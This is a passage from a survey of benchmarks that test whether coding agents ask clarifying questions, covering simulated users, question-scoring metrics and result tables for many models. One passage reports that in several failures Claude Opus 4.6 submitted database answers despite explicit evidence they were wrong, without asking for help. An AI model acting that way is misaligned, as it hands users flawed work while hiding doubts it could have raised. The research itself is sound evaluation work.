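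To test whether these users stay faithful to the originals, Wu and colleagues split each recorded session into separate requests and matched the simulated user's messages against them. The resulting score is

$$\text{Intent Coverage} = 0.70\, I_{\text{recall}} + 0.30\, I_{\text{precision}}$$

where recall measures how fully the simulated user repeats the original requests and precision measures how well its messages stay within their scope. Recall has the larger weight because leaving out a request changes the task.

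The scores fell between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven coding agents tested, and the score for GPT-5.5 was 0.68. Wu and colleagues emphasise how little the scores vary, since a simulator that treated agents differently would make the agents' results hard to compare. The scores themselves are less impressive, because recall of around 0.73 means the simulated users left out roughly a quarter of what the original users asked for. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a user has no reason to request something the agent has already done. But precision was only about 0.7, so the simulated users also fairly often asked for things the original users had not.

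Intent Coverage also doesn't account for timing. A simulated user that revealed every requirement in its first message could score well, even though it would make clarifying questions pointless.

Other simulators control more closely when the user makes requests. In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), the simulated user can make each request only when certain conditions hold. For instance, a user who objected to an agent committing code too early will object again only if the new agent does the same. The simulated user can also abandon a request after several turns without progress, or when a new fact makes it irrelevant.

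The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) can search the agent's workspace with commands such as git and grep, so it can check what the agent says it has done. Its persona is based on the "Expert Nitpicker", a type of developer common in the SWE-chat recordings who leaves nearly all the coding to the agent. This access risks letting the simulated user notice things in the code that such a developer would never look for.

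### Users who change the code and get it wrong

All the simulated users described so far are supposed to be right. Real users make mistakes, and they sometimes make changes themselves as well as sending messages. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions.

They tested how agents cope when such a change is wrong. Three models' attempts at each task first showed which parts of the code a repair was likely to involve. A separate agent, which could see the developers' fix, then wrote a small, plausible but mistaken edit near those parts. These edits averaged seven changed lines. Each had to fail the FAIL_TO_PASS tests both alone and combined with the developers' fix, so an agent couldn't succeed by simply adding the right code around it.

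When the agent being tested opened or changed the affected code, the system applied the edit and sent a message in the user's name. It could do this up to three times, so the simulated user might put the mistake back after the agent had removed it. The model that wrote the messages never saw the developers' fix, so it couldn't leak it.

The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5's rate fell by 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's mistaken code remained at the end.

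Tan and colleagues designed this as a stress test, so the 7.7 points don't estimate the harm done by ordinary user edits. Agents that kept the edit also weren't necessarily wrong. A user who restores the same code twice may have changed their mind, and an agent could reasonably follow the latest instruction, but the tests still check against the original issue. Asking which behaviour the user wants is the natural response, but it wouldn't help much in SWE-Touch, because the user's messages arrive only when the agent touches the edited code.

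### How simulated users compare with real ones

Kim, Wu and Kim made the most direct comparison on coding tasks. They took 89 recorded sessions, gave four types of simulator the conversation up to each real reply, and had a language model rate how closely the simulated reply matched the real one. Their own simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 and SWE-Together's scored 51.3, although SWE-Together's prompt contains the user's later messages word for word. An adapted version of the SWE-INTERACT simulator scored 35.0, and a model given only a list of goals scored 26.3.

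They then let the simulators respond to new agents and had a model label the errors. The table gives the share of replays in which each error occurred at least once:

| Simulator | Asked for something too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent continue where the user had stepped in | Left out a request that still applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
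| SWE-INTERACT's design | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The first column matters most for testing whether an agent asks questions, because a simulated user that mentions a requirement too early helps an agent that would otherwise have missed it. SWE-Together's simulated user rarely did this, but when a new agent departed from the recorded session, none of the user's prepared messages fit, and the user mostly told the agent to continue.

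Kim, Wu and Kim also built simulators of 16 developers from the developers' own sessions and asked the developers to judge the simulators' replies. The developers marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said the simulation kept insisting on a point they would have let go.

Sounding like a real user is a fairly weak test, however. For *SWE-Together*, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of conversations and chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A simulated user that passes this test can still have the wrong goal or approve bad work.

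Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users. SWE-Together's measures detected six but missed the rest, including a user who pursued a different goal from the original and one who favoured a particular agent.

Zhou and colleagues also ran six simulators on 351 real sessions, including web applications, games and design work. One simulator, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In a session about an on-screen gun sight for a video game, the real user complained that the colours were "just like not updating". The simulated user told the agent that `is_animated` was a property and that it should fix the calls in `presenter.py`. This simulated user does much of the debugging for the agent being tested.

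The simulated users could also be too easily pleased. In one pair of replays, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

These faults can change which agent looks best. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine agents by simulated users' reactions and compared the rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The closest match had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.67, which means that the simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The simulator with the highest overall score, which combined ranking agreement with measures of realistic behaviour, matched real users on about 26 pairs.

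None of these comparisons examines answers to clarifying questions about missing requirements. The recorded sessions consist largely of feedback on work the agent has already done, and a model that imitates such feedback well may still answer questions differently from a person. A direct test would put an agent's questions to the simulated user and to the person who wrote the request, then let the agent finish the task with each set of answers. It would show how often people skip a question, don't know the answer or get it wrong, and how much this reduces the benefit of asking.

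## How agents behave when an issue lacks details

Most coding agents rarely ask about missing details unless instructed to. When they do ask, the answers usually help, but their questions often cover only some of the details they need. An agent can also ask good questions and then use the answers poorly, so researchers score the decision to ask, the questions and the final code separately.

### Scoring an agent's questions

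The missed-question rate, $m$, is the share of incomplete requests on which the agent doesn't ask. The needless-question rate, $n$, is the share of complete requests on which it does. If a share $s$ of all requests is incomplete, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - [\,s\,m + (1-s)\,n\,]$$

Accuracy doesn't show which error an agent makes, and it depends heavily on $s$. The four agents in this table are invented. The last column assumes that 13% of requests are incomplete, roughly the share of GitHub issues that a majority of OpenAI's annotators flagged.

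| Agent | Missed | Needless | Accuracy, half incomplete | Accuracy, 13% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 100% | 0% | 50% | 87% |
| Always asks | 0% | 100% | 50% | 13% |
| Asks rarely | 40% | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Asks readily | 0% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

The agent that rarely asks and the one that readily asks look equally good on the balanced set, although the first leaves missing details unresolved and the second asks its user unnecessary questions. When 13% of requests are incomplete, the agent that never asks, which cannot detect incomplete requests at all, outperforms the one that readily asks.

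Other measures look at the questions themselves. Key question coverage is the share of the missing details that an agent's questions reach. The number of questions indicates the burden on the user, and it is a better guide than the number of messages, since one message can contain five questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) combine coverage, under the name of recall, with precision, the share of questions that target a missing detail:

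$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that uncovers four of five missing details but asks 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an F1 of 14.5%. F1 can't replace the needless-question rate, though, because recall can't be calculated for a complete request, which has no missing details.

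### Whether agents ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the test that mixed complete issues with reduced ones, using six models from 2024 and 2025 and three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the model to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate prompt, they told it to check carefully for missing information first, and in the strong prompt they added that even minor ambiguities could affect the outcome. Each cell gives the percentages of missed questions, needless questions and correct decisions, in that order.

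| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 / 74 | 42 / 10 / 74 | 18 / 3 / 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 / 60 | 9 / 24 / 84 | 10 / 36 / 76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 / 54 | 90 / 2 / 57 | 66 / 6 / 63 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 / 30 / 69 | 83 / 8 / 57 | 94 / 4 / 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 / 48 | 9 / 95 / 47 | 6 / 93 / 52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 50 |

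Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but only with the strong prompt. Encouraging the other models to ask had no predictable effect. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the prompt encouraged it more, while Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every issue, whether or not it was complete. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, possibly because of how it was trained.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's 84% under the moderate prompt is close to Sonnet 4's 89%, but the two agents would differ more in how often their questions were needed if incomplete requests were rare. If only 13% of requests were incomplete and the error rates stayed the same, about 80% of the requests that Sonnet 4 asked about would really be incomplete, compared with 36% for Sonnet 3.5. Users would probably tolerate Sonnet 4's questions but switch Sonnet 3.5 off.

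Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked within the first three turns. An agent that spent longer reading the code before asking would count as not having asked, so some of the missed-question rates may be too high.

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) cite Baumann and colleagues' finding that agents in recorded real sessions sought clarification only 1 to 2% of the time. King and Flanigan's benchmark turns the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. Each opens with a short paraphrase of the issue's title. A simulated user has the full text, and every agent has a tool for messaging that user. They compared three agents: OpenHands with its usual instructions, OpenHands with instructions to resolve ambiguity by asking, and their own agent, which writes a checklist of the details it needs and marks the ones still missing.

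| Issues solved | Usual instructions | Told to ask | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

With the usual instructions, GPT-5's solve rate was 13 points higher than that of the much cheaper GPT-5-mini. The difference almost disappeared when both were instructed to ask. Those few sentences of instruction raised GPT-5-mini's solve rate by 20 points, so it is worth trying a different prompt before paying for a larger model. The checklist further improved three of the four models but made Devstral worse.

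### When silence costs little

Models that ask more questions don't always lose less performance when details are missing. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems, 1.65 on average. Each reply had to be either finished code or exactly one question, and the model could ask questions for up to six rounds.

| Model | Questions per problem | Solved after any questions | Solved with the complete text |
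|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about five times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, yet both scored about 11 points lower than they did on the complete problems. Gemini asked the most and lost 14 points. Letting Claude reason for longer slightly raised its score on complete problems but didn't make it ask more questions.

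The remaining text still implied some of the deleted details, which may explain part of this. In one failure that Fang and colleagues present, they deleted the statement that a stack of cards will never be empty, and the model wrote code that starts with an empty stack and crashes. But the remaining text still mentions that the stack has 100 cards. In another case they deleted an example, and the model failed to return the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions), although the instruction to find the shortest one was still there. These are ordinary coding mistakes, and a careful programmer wouldn't need to ask about either point.

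Contest problems repeat much of their content, so these results are weak evidence of how much a missing requirement lowers performance on repository tasks. Fang and colleagues also tested models that had no tools for searching a repository, and they note that agents may behave differently.

### Exploring first and asking second

Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every agent to ask questions in their main experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0. The researchers estimated how much each agent learned by converting its information before and after the conversation into numerical vectors and measuring the distance between them. The distance was 0.171 for Sonnet 4 and 0.179 for Qwen, so Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much with a third fewer questions. The researchers attribute this to Sonnet 4's habit of exploring the code first and asking only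 about what it couldn't find there.

That comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen, which had no opportunity to explore first. Because it kept ignoring the instruction to ask, the researchers gave it a special prompt that required it to output only questions before starting work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V2 are a better comparison, since neither had this extra step. Sonnet 3.5 explored and then asked 3.8 questions, while DeepSeek immediately asked 4.6, some of them about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know. The difference is smaller but in the same direction.

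The vector measure is also crude because it gives every new fact the same weight. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 scored almost the same on it (0.135 and 0.136), but Haiku solved 26.8% of the issues and Sonnet 39.6%.

Stronger evidence for exploring comes from Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They had people remove or obscure three to five details in each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Many of these gaps show up only once the work has started. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions before opening the project will miss most gaps of this kind.

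A concrete proposal can get more information from a user than an open question. In one of King and Flanigan's conversations, a user wanted a function to accept either a set of values or nothing. The checklist agent asked what should happen with other kinds of input and suggested converting them to a set. The user replied that the function should raise an error instead. The agent without a checklist assumed that nobody would pass in anything else, and its code violated the requirement.

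### How much of the missing information questions reach

Agents cover more of the missing details when a prompt tells them not to guess. In *ClarEval*, Li and colleagues gave eleven agents this instruction and a set of short exercises, all incomplete. The agents' first replies covered 77 to 87% of the key questions. Over a whole conversation, they recovered between 39% (CodeLlama-70B) and 95% (GPT5-Coder) of the missing technical constraints. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%.

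GPT5-Coder also needed the fewest turns to recover a constraint, 1.5 on average, because it put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 because it tended to ask for one detail and identify the next gap only after getting an answer. Average turn counts can make a weak agent look better than it is because they cover only the constraints the agent recovers. Aider-GPT5 averaged 1.6 turns but recovered just 40% of the constraints.

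Li and colleagues also report that most agents covered fewer key questions when the conversation continued past the first reply. Aider-GPT5's coverage fell from 83% to 38%. This is odd because they define the second figure as coverage over all turns, including the first, so further questions cannot lower it. They conclude that reading a first request and conducting a dialogue are distinct skills, but a difference in how they ran or scored the two tests seems at least as likely an explanation.

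To show how much clarification matters, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write code directly from incomplete requests and from clarified ones. It solved 8.9% of the incomplete requests and 89.0% of the clarified ones. The difference is huge, but the incomplete requests included ones such as "Write a function to process them", which nobody could answer without asking. Li and colleagues call vague terms the hardest kind of gap because GPT-4o solved only 11 of HumanEval's 164 exercises (6.7%) when the requests contained them. It solved 16 and 17 with the other two kinds of gap, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

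Coverage was much lower on *ClarifyCodeBench*. With one detail missing, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about it 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27%, and the other models did worse. With two missing, Gemini did best, asking about both 8% of the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to clarify breaks down as more details are missing. But a model with a 27% chance of asking about each detail would ask about both roughly 7% of the time even if the second were no harder to notice than the first. The distinction matters little to the user, because one unasked question can be enough to produce the wrong program.

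The same arithmetic explains much of the very low success rate in *HiL-Bench*. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and one that finds 55% of them independently will find all four in a task only 9% of the time. These are the results for the 150 software tasks, with success counted over three attempts:

| Model | Gaps found | Relevant questions | F1 | Solved, able to ask | Solved, complete information |
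|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24% | 57% | 33% | 2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 43% | 48% | 32% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 48% | 41% | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 30% | 9% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 27% | 31% | 15% | not reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14% | 55% | 22% | 0% | not reported |

Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and excluded any missing detail that common engineering practice would supply. This makes *HiL-Bench* a demanding test of whether an agent can find missing details, but its success rates don't predict how often ordinary requests will go wrong.

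Agents also don't always ask when they notice a problem. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify failures on the database tasks. In 8 of 20 failures where Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked for help each time.

### What agents do with the answers

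All six models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' main experiment solved significantly more issues in the interactive condition than in the hidden one, and significantly more again in the full condition. The table shows how close the answers brought each model to its performance in the full condition. The last column divides the first by the second.

| Model | Solved, interactive | Share of full performance | Implied full rate |
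|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62%, or 41.8% | 89% | 69%, or 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | up to 80% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | up to 80% | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | about 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55%, or 46% | not stated | not stated |

The paper is inconsistent about two models' rates, so each has two figures. For Claude Sonnet 4, the higher figure is probably right. The lower one would put its full rate below Sonnet 3.5's, but the paper describes substantial gains from the older model to the newer one.

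The paper's headline claim is that interaction improves performance by up to 74%. This must be a relative gain, since no model solved as many as 74% of the issues in the interactive condition. The paper doesn't name the model, but if it was Claude Sonnet 3.5, the solve rate would have risen 17 points, from about 23% to 39.6%. Since that model solved about 50% of issues when given full details, interaction would have closed a little over 60% of the gap, which is a good result but well short of the 80% in the table.

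Some agents ask for information and then ignore it. After the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it searched the code again and found the same files by itself. GPT-5 failed to follow up on an unanswered question in one of King and Flanigan's cases, where the right solution was to raise an error for improper inputs. It sent the user a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't return to the question about improper inputs, and wrote code that silently skips such inputs. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions about the same issue.

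To check whether the answers caused the improvement, King and Flanigan ran the checklist agent on 50 issues with a user who replied only that they weren't available. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, Qwen 3 Coder's from 38% to 26% and Devstral's from 42% to 32%. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-5-mini without answers and worse with them, but the difference was only a few issues in either case.

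It is unclear whether asking also saves the agent work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps in the hidden condition and 75 in the interactive condition. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, agents averaged 61 steps with the usual instructions and about 50 when told to ask. Sonnet 4 explored the code thoroughly whether or not it had answers, which may explain why the two results differ.

### Where agents fail with nobody to ask

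An agent working alone has to recover unstated requirements from the project. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents fail to do this, using 163 recent issues from 31 Python and Java repositories. They left the issues unedited. From the developers' discussion, solution and tests, they reconstructed the requirements that each issue left unstated, about 4.5 on average, and a plan detailed enough for another agent to reproduce the solution. This let them trace a failed run to the stage where it first went seriously wrong.

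The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the issues. In 46.7% of runs, they failed mainly because they missed a requirement or planned badly, and in the remaining runs, about 22%, they failed later, while writing or submitting the code. Missed requirements were the largest problem, accounting for 24.5 to 46.0% of runs.

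These are recent models, so missing requirements still matter despite better coding ability. But agents also miss some requirements they shouldn't need to ask about. One issue reports that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces it should keep. Zhou and colleagues list as an unstated requirement that comma-separated imports must work as before, and a careful developer would make sure of that without asking. Other unstated requirements may be like the wording of the scikit-learn warning, which no user could have supplied. Asking the user would therefore probably have prevented a smaller share of failures than the 24.5 to 46.0%, though the study doesn't measure this.

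### What has improved with stronger models

Agents have improved most clearly at using the answers they get. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about as many questions as Sonnet 3.5 but reached 89% of its full performance, compared with at most 80% for Sonnet 3.5. Part of this gain comes from better programming, since Sonnet 4 also did better when it had nobody to ask.

Some newer models are more willing to ask questions, but the increase has not been steady. On the software tasks in *HiL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 asked 1.8 questions per task. GPT-5.5 asked about 4.5, judging by its reported rates, and found twice as many gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 found no more gaps than Opus 4.6. It solved 15% of the tasks instead of 9%, a difference of only eight or nine tasks.

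On software tasks, GPT-5.5's questions were less often relevant than GPT-5.4's (43% against 52%), so it found more gaps mainly by asking more questions. On database tasks, 69% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% of GPT-5.4's, and it found 52% of the gaps, compared with 23%.

It is unknown whether the newer models also ask more questions when nothing is missing. *ClarEval*, *ClarifyCodeBench* and *HiL-Bench* score questions only on incomplete requests, so the best evidence on needless questions in these studies still comes from the six older models in *Ambig-SWE*. GPT-5.5 may have become better at recognising gaps, or it may just ask more about everything. Counting its questions on the same tasks with the details restored would help show which.

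## Clarifying requirements for whole projects and long sessions

A new program has many interdependent requirements, so a single mistake can spoil the rest. Some gaps in the requirements are hard to notice before the work begins, as Hamblin and colleagues found with design proposals. By the time a gap appears, the client may have stopped answering messages.

In *SWE-Clar*, the agent can question the client only before it starts coding. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows questions throughout the work. The simulated users in *SWE-INTERACT* and *SWE-Together*, by Wu and colleagues, mostly react to what the agent has already done.

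| Benchmark | Tasks | When the agent learns what is missing | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | 100 new programs based on paid commissions | Before coding, by asking | All acceptance tests pass |
| SWE-INTERACT | 75 changes to existing projects | Mostly after the user has reviewed some code | The original task's tests and scoring rules |
| SWE-Together | 109 recorded sessions | When the agent's progress prompts the user to speak | A language model's score of at least 0.85 |
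| ICAE-Bench | 480 programs built from scratch | During the work, with up to 16 questions | Share of test cases passed |

### Questions first, then two separate runs

For *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues began with 122 Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. They kept 100 that they could reproduce locally and check with tests. The agent receives an incomplete request and some starter files. It can read the files and ask a simulated client any number of questions, but it can't write code until it ends the conversation. After that, the client gives no help. This design suits Upwork, where clients revealed early on most of the requirements they added to their original requests.

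Two separate runs then start from the frozen conversation. In one, the agent builds the program, and a single failed acceptance test fails the task. In the other, it answers questions about how the program should behave (512 across the 100 tasks). An answer earns 1 if it covers everything that matters, 0.5 if it leaves out something important and 0 if it contradicts the requirement or has no useful content. The runs have to be separate because the questions reveal information. For example, an agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund would learn that some don't.

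| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

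The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the pass rates of Astra (58 to 76%) and Opus 5 (53 to 72%) overlap. Astra also analysed the original client conversations and helped write the questions, tests and reference solutions. Where a client's wishes could be read in two ways, the tests may follow the reading that Astra would be more likely to choose. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed, but a reasonable reading would pass that check even if the client had meant something else.

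GPT-5.6 Luna is also one of the models tested, even though it plays the client, reviews the client's replies and grades the answers. It got the lowest score on the questions, so grading its own answers can't have helped it much.

These results don't show whether an agent would ask without being told to. Its instructions tell it to clarify the request, especially how the client will run the program and what the inputs and outputs should be.

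Astra's programs met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but Astra completed only 67% of the tasks. If its failures were spread at random, it would complete about 54% of tasks with five requirements, so its failures tend to fall in the same tasks.

### With no client, with one and with complete requirements

Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models on all 100 tasks under three conditions, which correspond to the hidden, interactive and full conditions:

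| | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 76% |

Complete requirements raised Luna's pass rate by 69 points over having no client. Asking questions recovered 43 of those points:

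$$\frac{49-6}{75-6} = \frac{43}{69} \approx 62\%$$

For Flash, asking recovered 34 of 66 points, or 52%. Both models closed much more of the gap on individual requirements than on whole tasks, because one unmet requirement can make a task fail even when everything else works.

The very low scores without a client may exaggerate the value of asking. The tests can run only if the program uses the agreed commands and field names, so an agent that can't ask may fail for choosing a different field name, which a real client might not care about.

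Luna passed 75% of tasks when given complete requirements, while Astra passed 67% after asking questions. Luna also usually costs about a fiftieth as much per task. A client who can write a thorough specification may therefore gain more from doing so than from paying for a stronger model. But writing one takes time, and many clients don't know all their requirements in advance.

### Obtaining a requirement and understanding it

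The agents often stopped asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34 to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. A requirement counted as fully revealed only if the client had stated every important condition. The agents had to infer the rest from partial answers and the starter files, and they often succeeded.

Receiving a complete answer wasn't always enough either. The models answered 2.8 to 6.4% of the questions about fully revealed requirements wrong and another 2.4 to 14.9% incompletely. An agent can obtain a requirement from the client without understanding it well enough to work out what the program should do, and key question coverage can't detect this.

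This finding rests on a small number of errors. Astra got about 8 of 249 fully revealed requirements wrong, across 100 tasks. A language model helped decide which requirements the client had fully revealed, and another graded the answers, so a few of the 8 may be labelling errors. Misunderstanding a complete answer appears to be a real problem, but a much smaller one than never getting the answer.

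An agent can also understand a requirement and still write code that violates it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error and that a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its program first converted its input to a list. This turned an empty dictionary, which is invalid, into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results instead of an error. In another task, Luna's answer about a filter omitted the case where nothing matches, but its program handled that case correctly.

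Most failures by Astra, the strongest model, were of the first kind. Its code failed the tests for about 11% of the requirements, and it had correctly answered the questions about two thirds of those. GLM-5.3 Flash had done so for only a third of the requirements its code failed. However, agents may know less while coding than their answers suggest, because each question names its topic, which reminds the agent of a rule it might overlook when building the program.

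### Asking before coding or during it

When Li and colleagues let the two cheaper models mix questions with coding, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their scores on the requirement questions also fell, by 13 and 22 points respectively.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with newer answers. Alternatively, agents allowed to start coding may ask less because they can fill gaps with guesses and keep going. Gulati and colleagues found that late answers still helped with repository tasks, but the researchers supplied those answers, so the agents didn't have to decide to ask. This comparison didn't test an agent that had to settle the essentials first but could still ask later, which might do better than either version here.

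### Requirements that come up during review

An agent can't learn a requirement by asking early if the user hasn't thought of it yet. The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* behaves like a busy developer who opens with a vague request and approves any reasonable plan. If the agent asks for details at this stage, the user mostly tells it to check the repository or use its own judgment. After the agent submits code, the user reviews it and raises one problem at a time.

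The tasks come from three existing benchmarks, so the same tests can score an agent that gets the full text at the start:

| Model | Solved with the full text | Solved with the reviewing user | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09, then $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78, then $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55, then $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
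| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96, then $6.10 |

Missing information explains only part of the drop. By the end of their sessions, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, according to a language model that scored their code. Yet most of their submissions failed the tests. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts by all the models. Forgotten requirements and technical bugs each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings about 14%.

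One user asked for a callback that notifies a program when it stops being the active reader of a message queue. The user later asked for a command to choose the active reader by hand. The agent built the command, but it didn't notify the reader it replaced. Both requirements were already in the conversation, so another question wouldn't have helped. The agent needed to check the new feature against the earlier request.

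About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. In one case, the user described a function that takes two inputs, but the tests also called it with one. Those failures result from flaws in the benchmark rather than in the agent.

The slow release of requirements also explains only part of the drop. With a more forthcoming simulated user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 25.3% and 22.7% in the matching runs with the reviewing user. Both were still far below their rates with the full text. The simulated user probably lost some details when retelling the requirements, and the agents may also have handled instructions spread over several messages less well than a single document.

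An agent can sometimes write a good plan from a vague opening message. In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to match imported authors by their external identifiers and to report an error on conflicts. GPT-5.5 explored the repository and wrote a plan that covered 96 of 100 points on the scoring list. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan, based on the same message, covered 19. Among other things, it omitted several rules for merging identifiers and handling conflicts.

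### How much the user has to correct

A final pass rate doesn't show how much work the user had to do. For *SWE-Together*, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions as tasks and counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

A correction tells the agent that its work is wrong or incomplete. A nudge only hints at a problem, so five nudges count as much as one correction.

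Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs with an average User Correction of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between pass rate and User Correction was −0.92, as expected, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. But GLM-5.1 needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 (1.54 against 1.59), even though it passed fewer of its runs (52% against 58%).

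The correction counts are probably too low because, as Kim, Wu and Kim found, these simulated users often let a new agent continue where the original user had stepped in. The pass rates also look worse than they should. The code saved from the original sessions would pass only about 78% of the tasks for which it exists, partly because the scoring includes things a code change can't show, such as explaining the cause of a bug to the user.

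Much of this feedback can't be replaced by questions at the start. A user may object to the agent's approach, or ask for a follow-up after seeing the result, and neither is a missing detail that the agent could have asked about.

### Turning answers into a working program

Peng and colleagues built their tasks by reducing detailed specifications of open-source programs to short requests, from about 6,800 tokens to 280 on average. An agent can ask up to 16 questions, and each reply reveals at most three hidden points.

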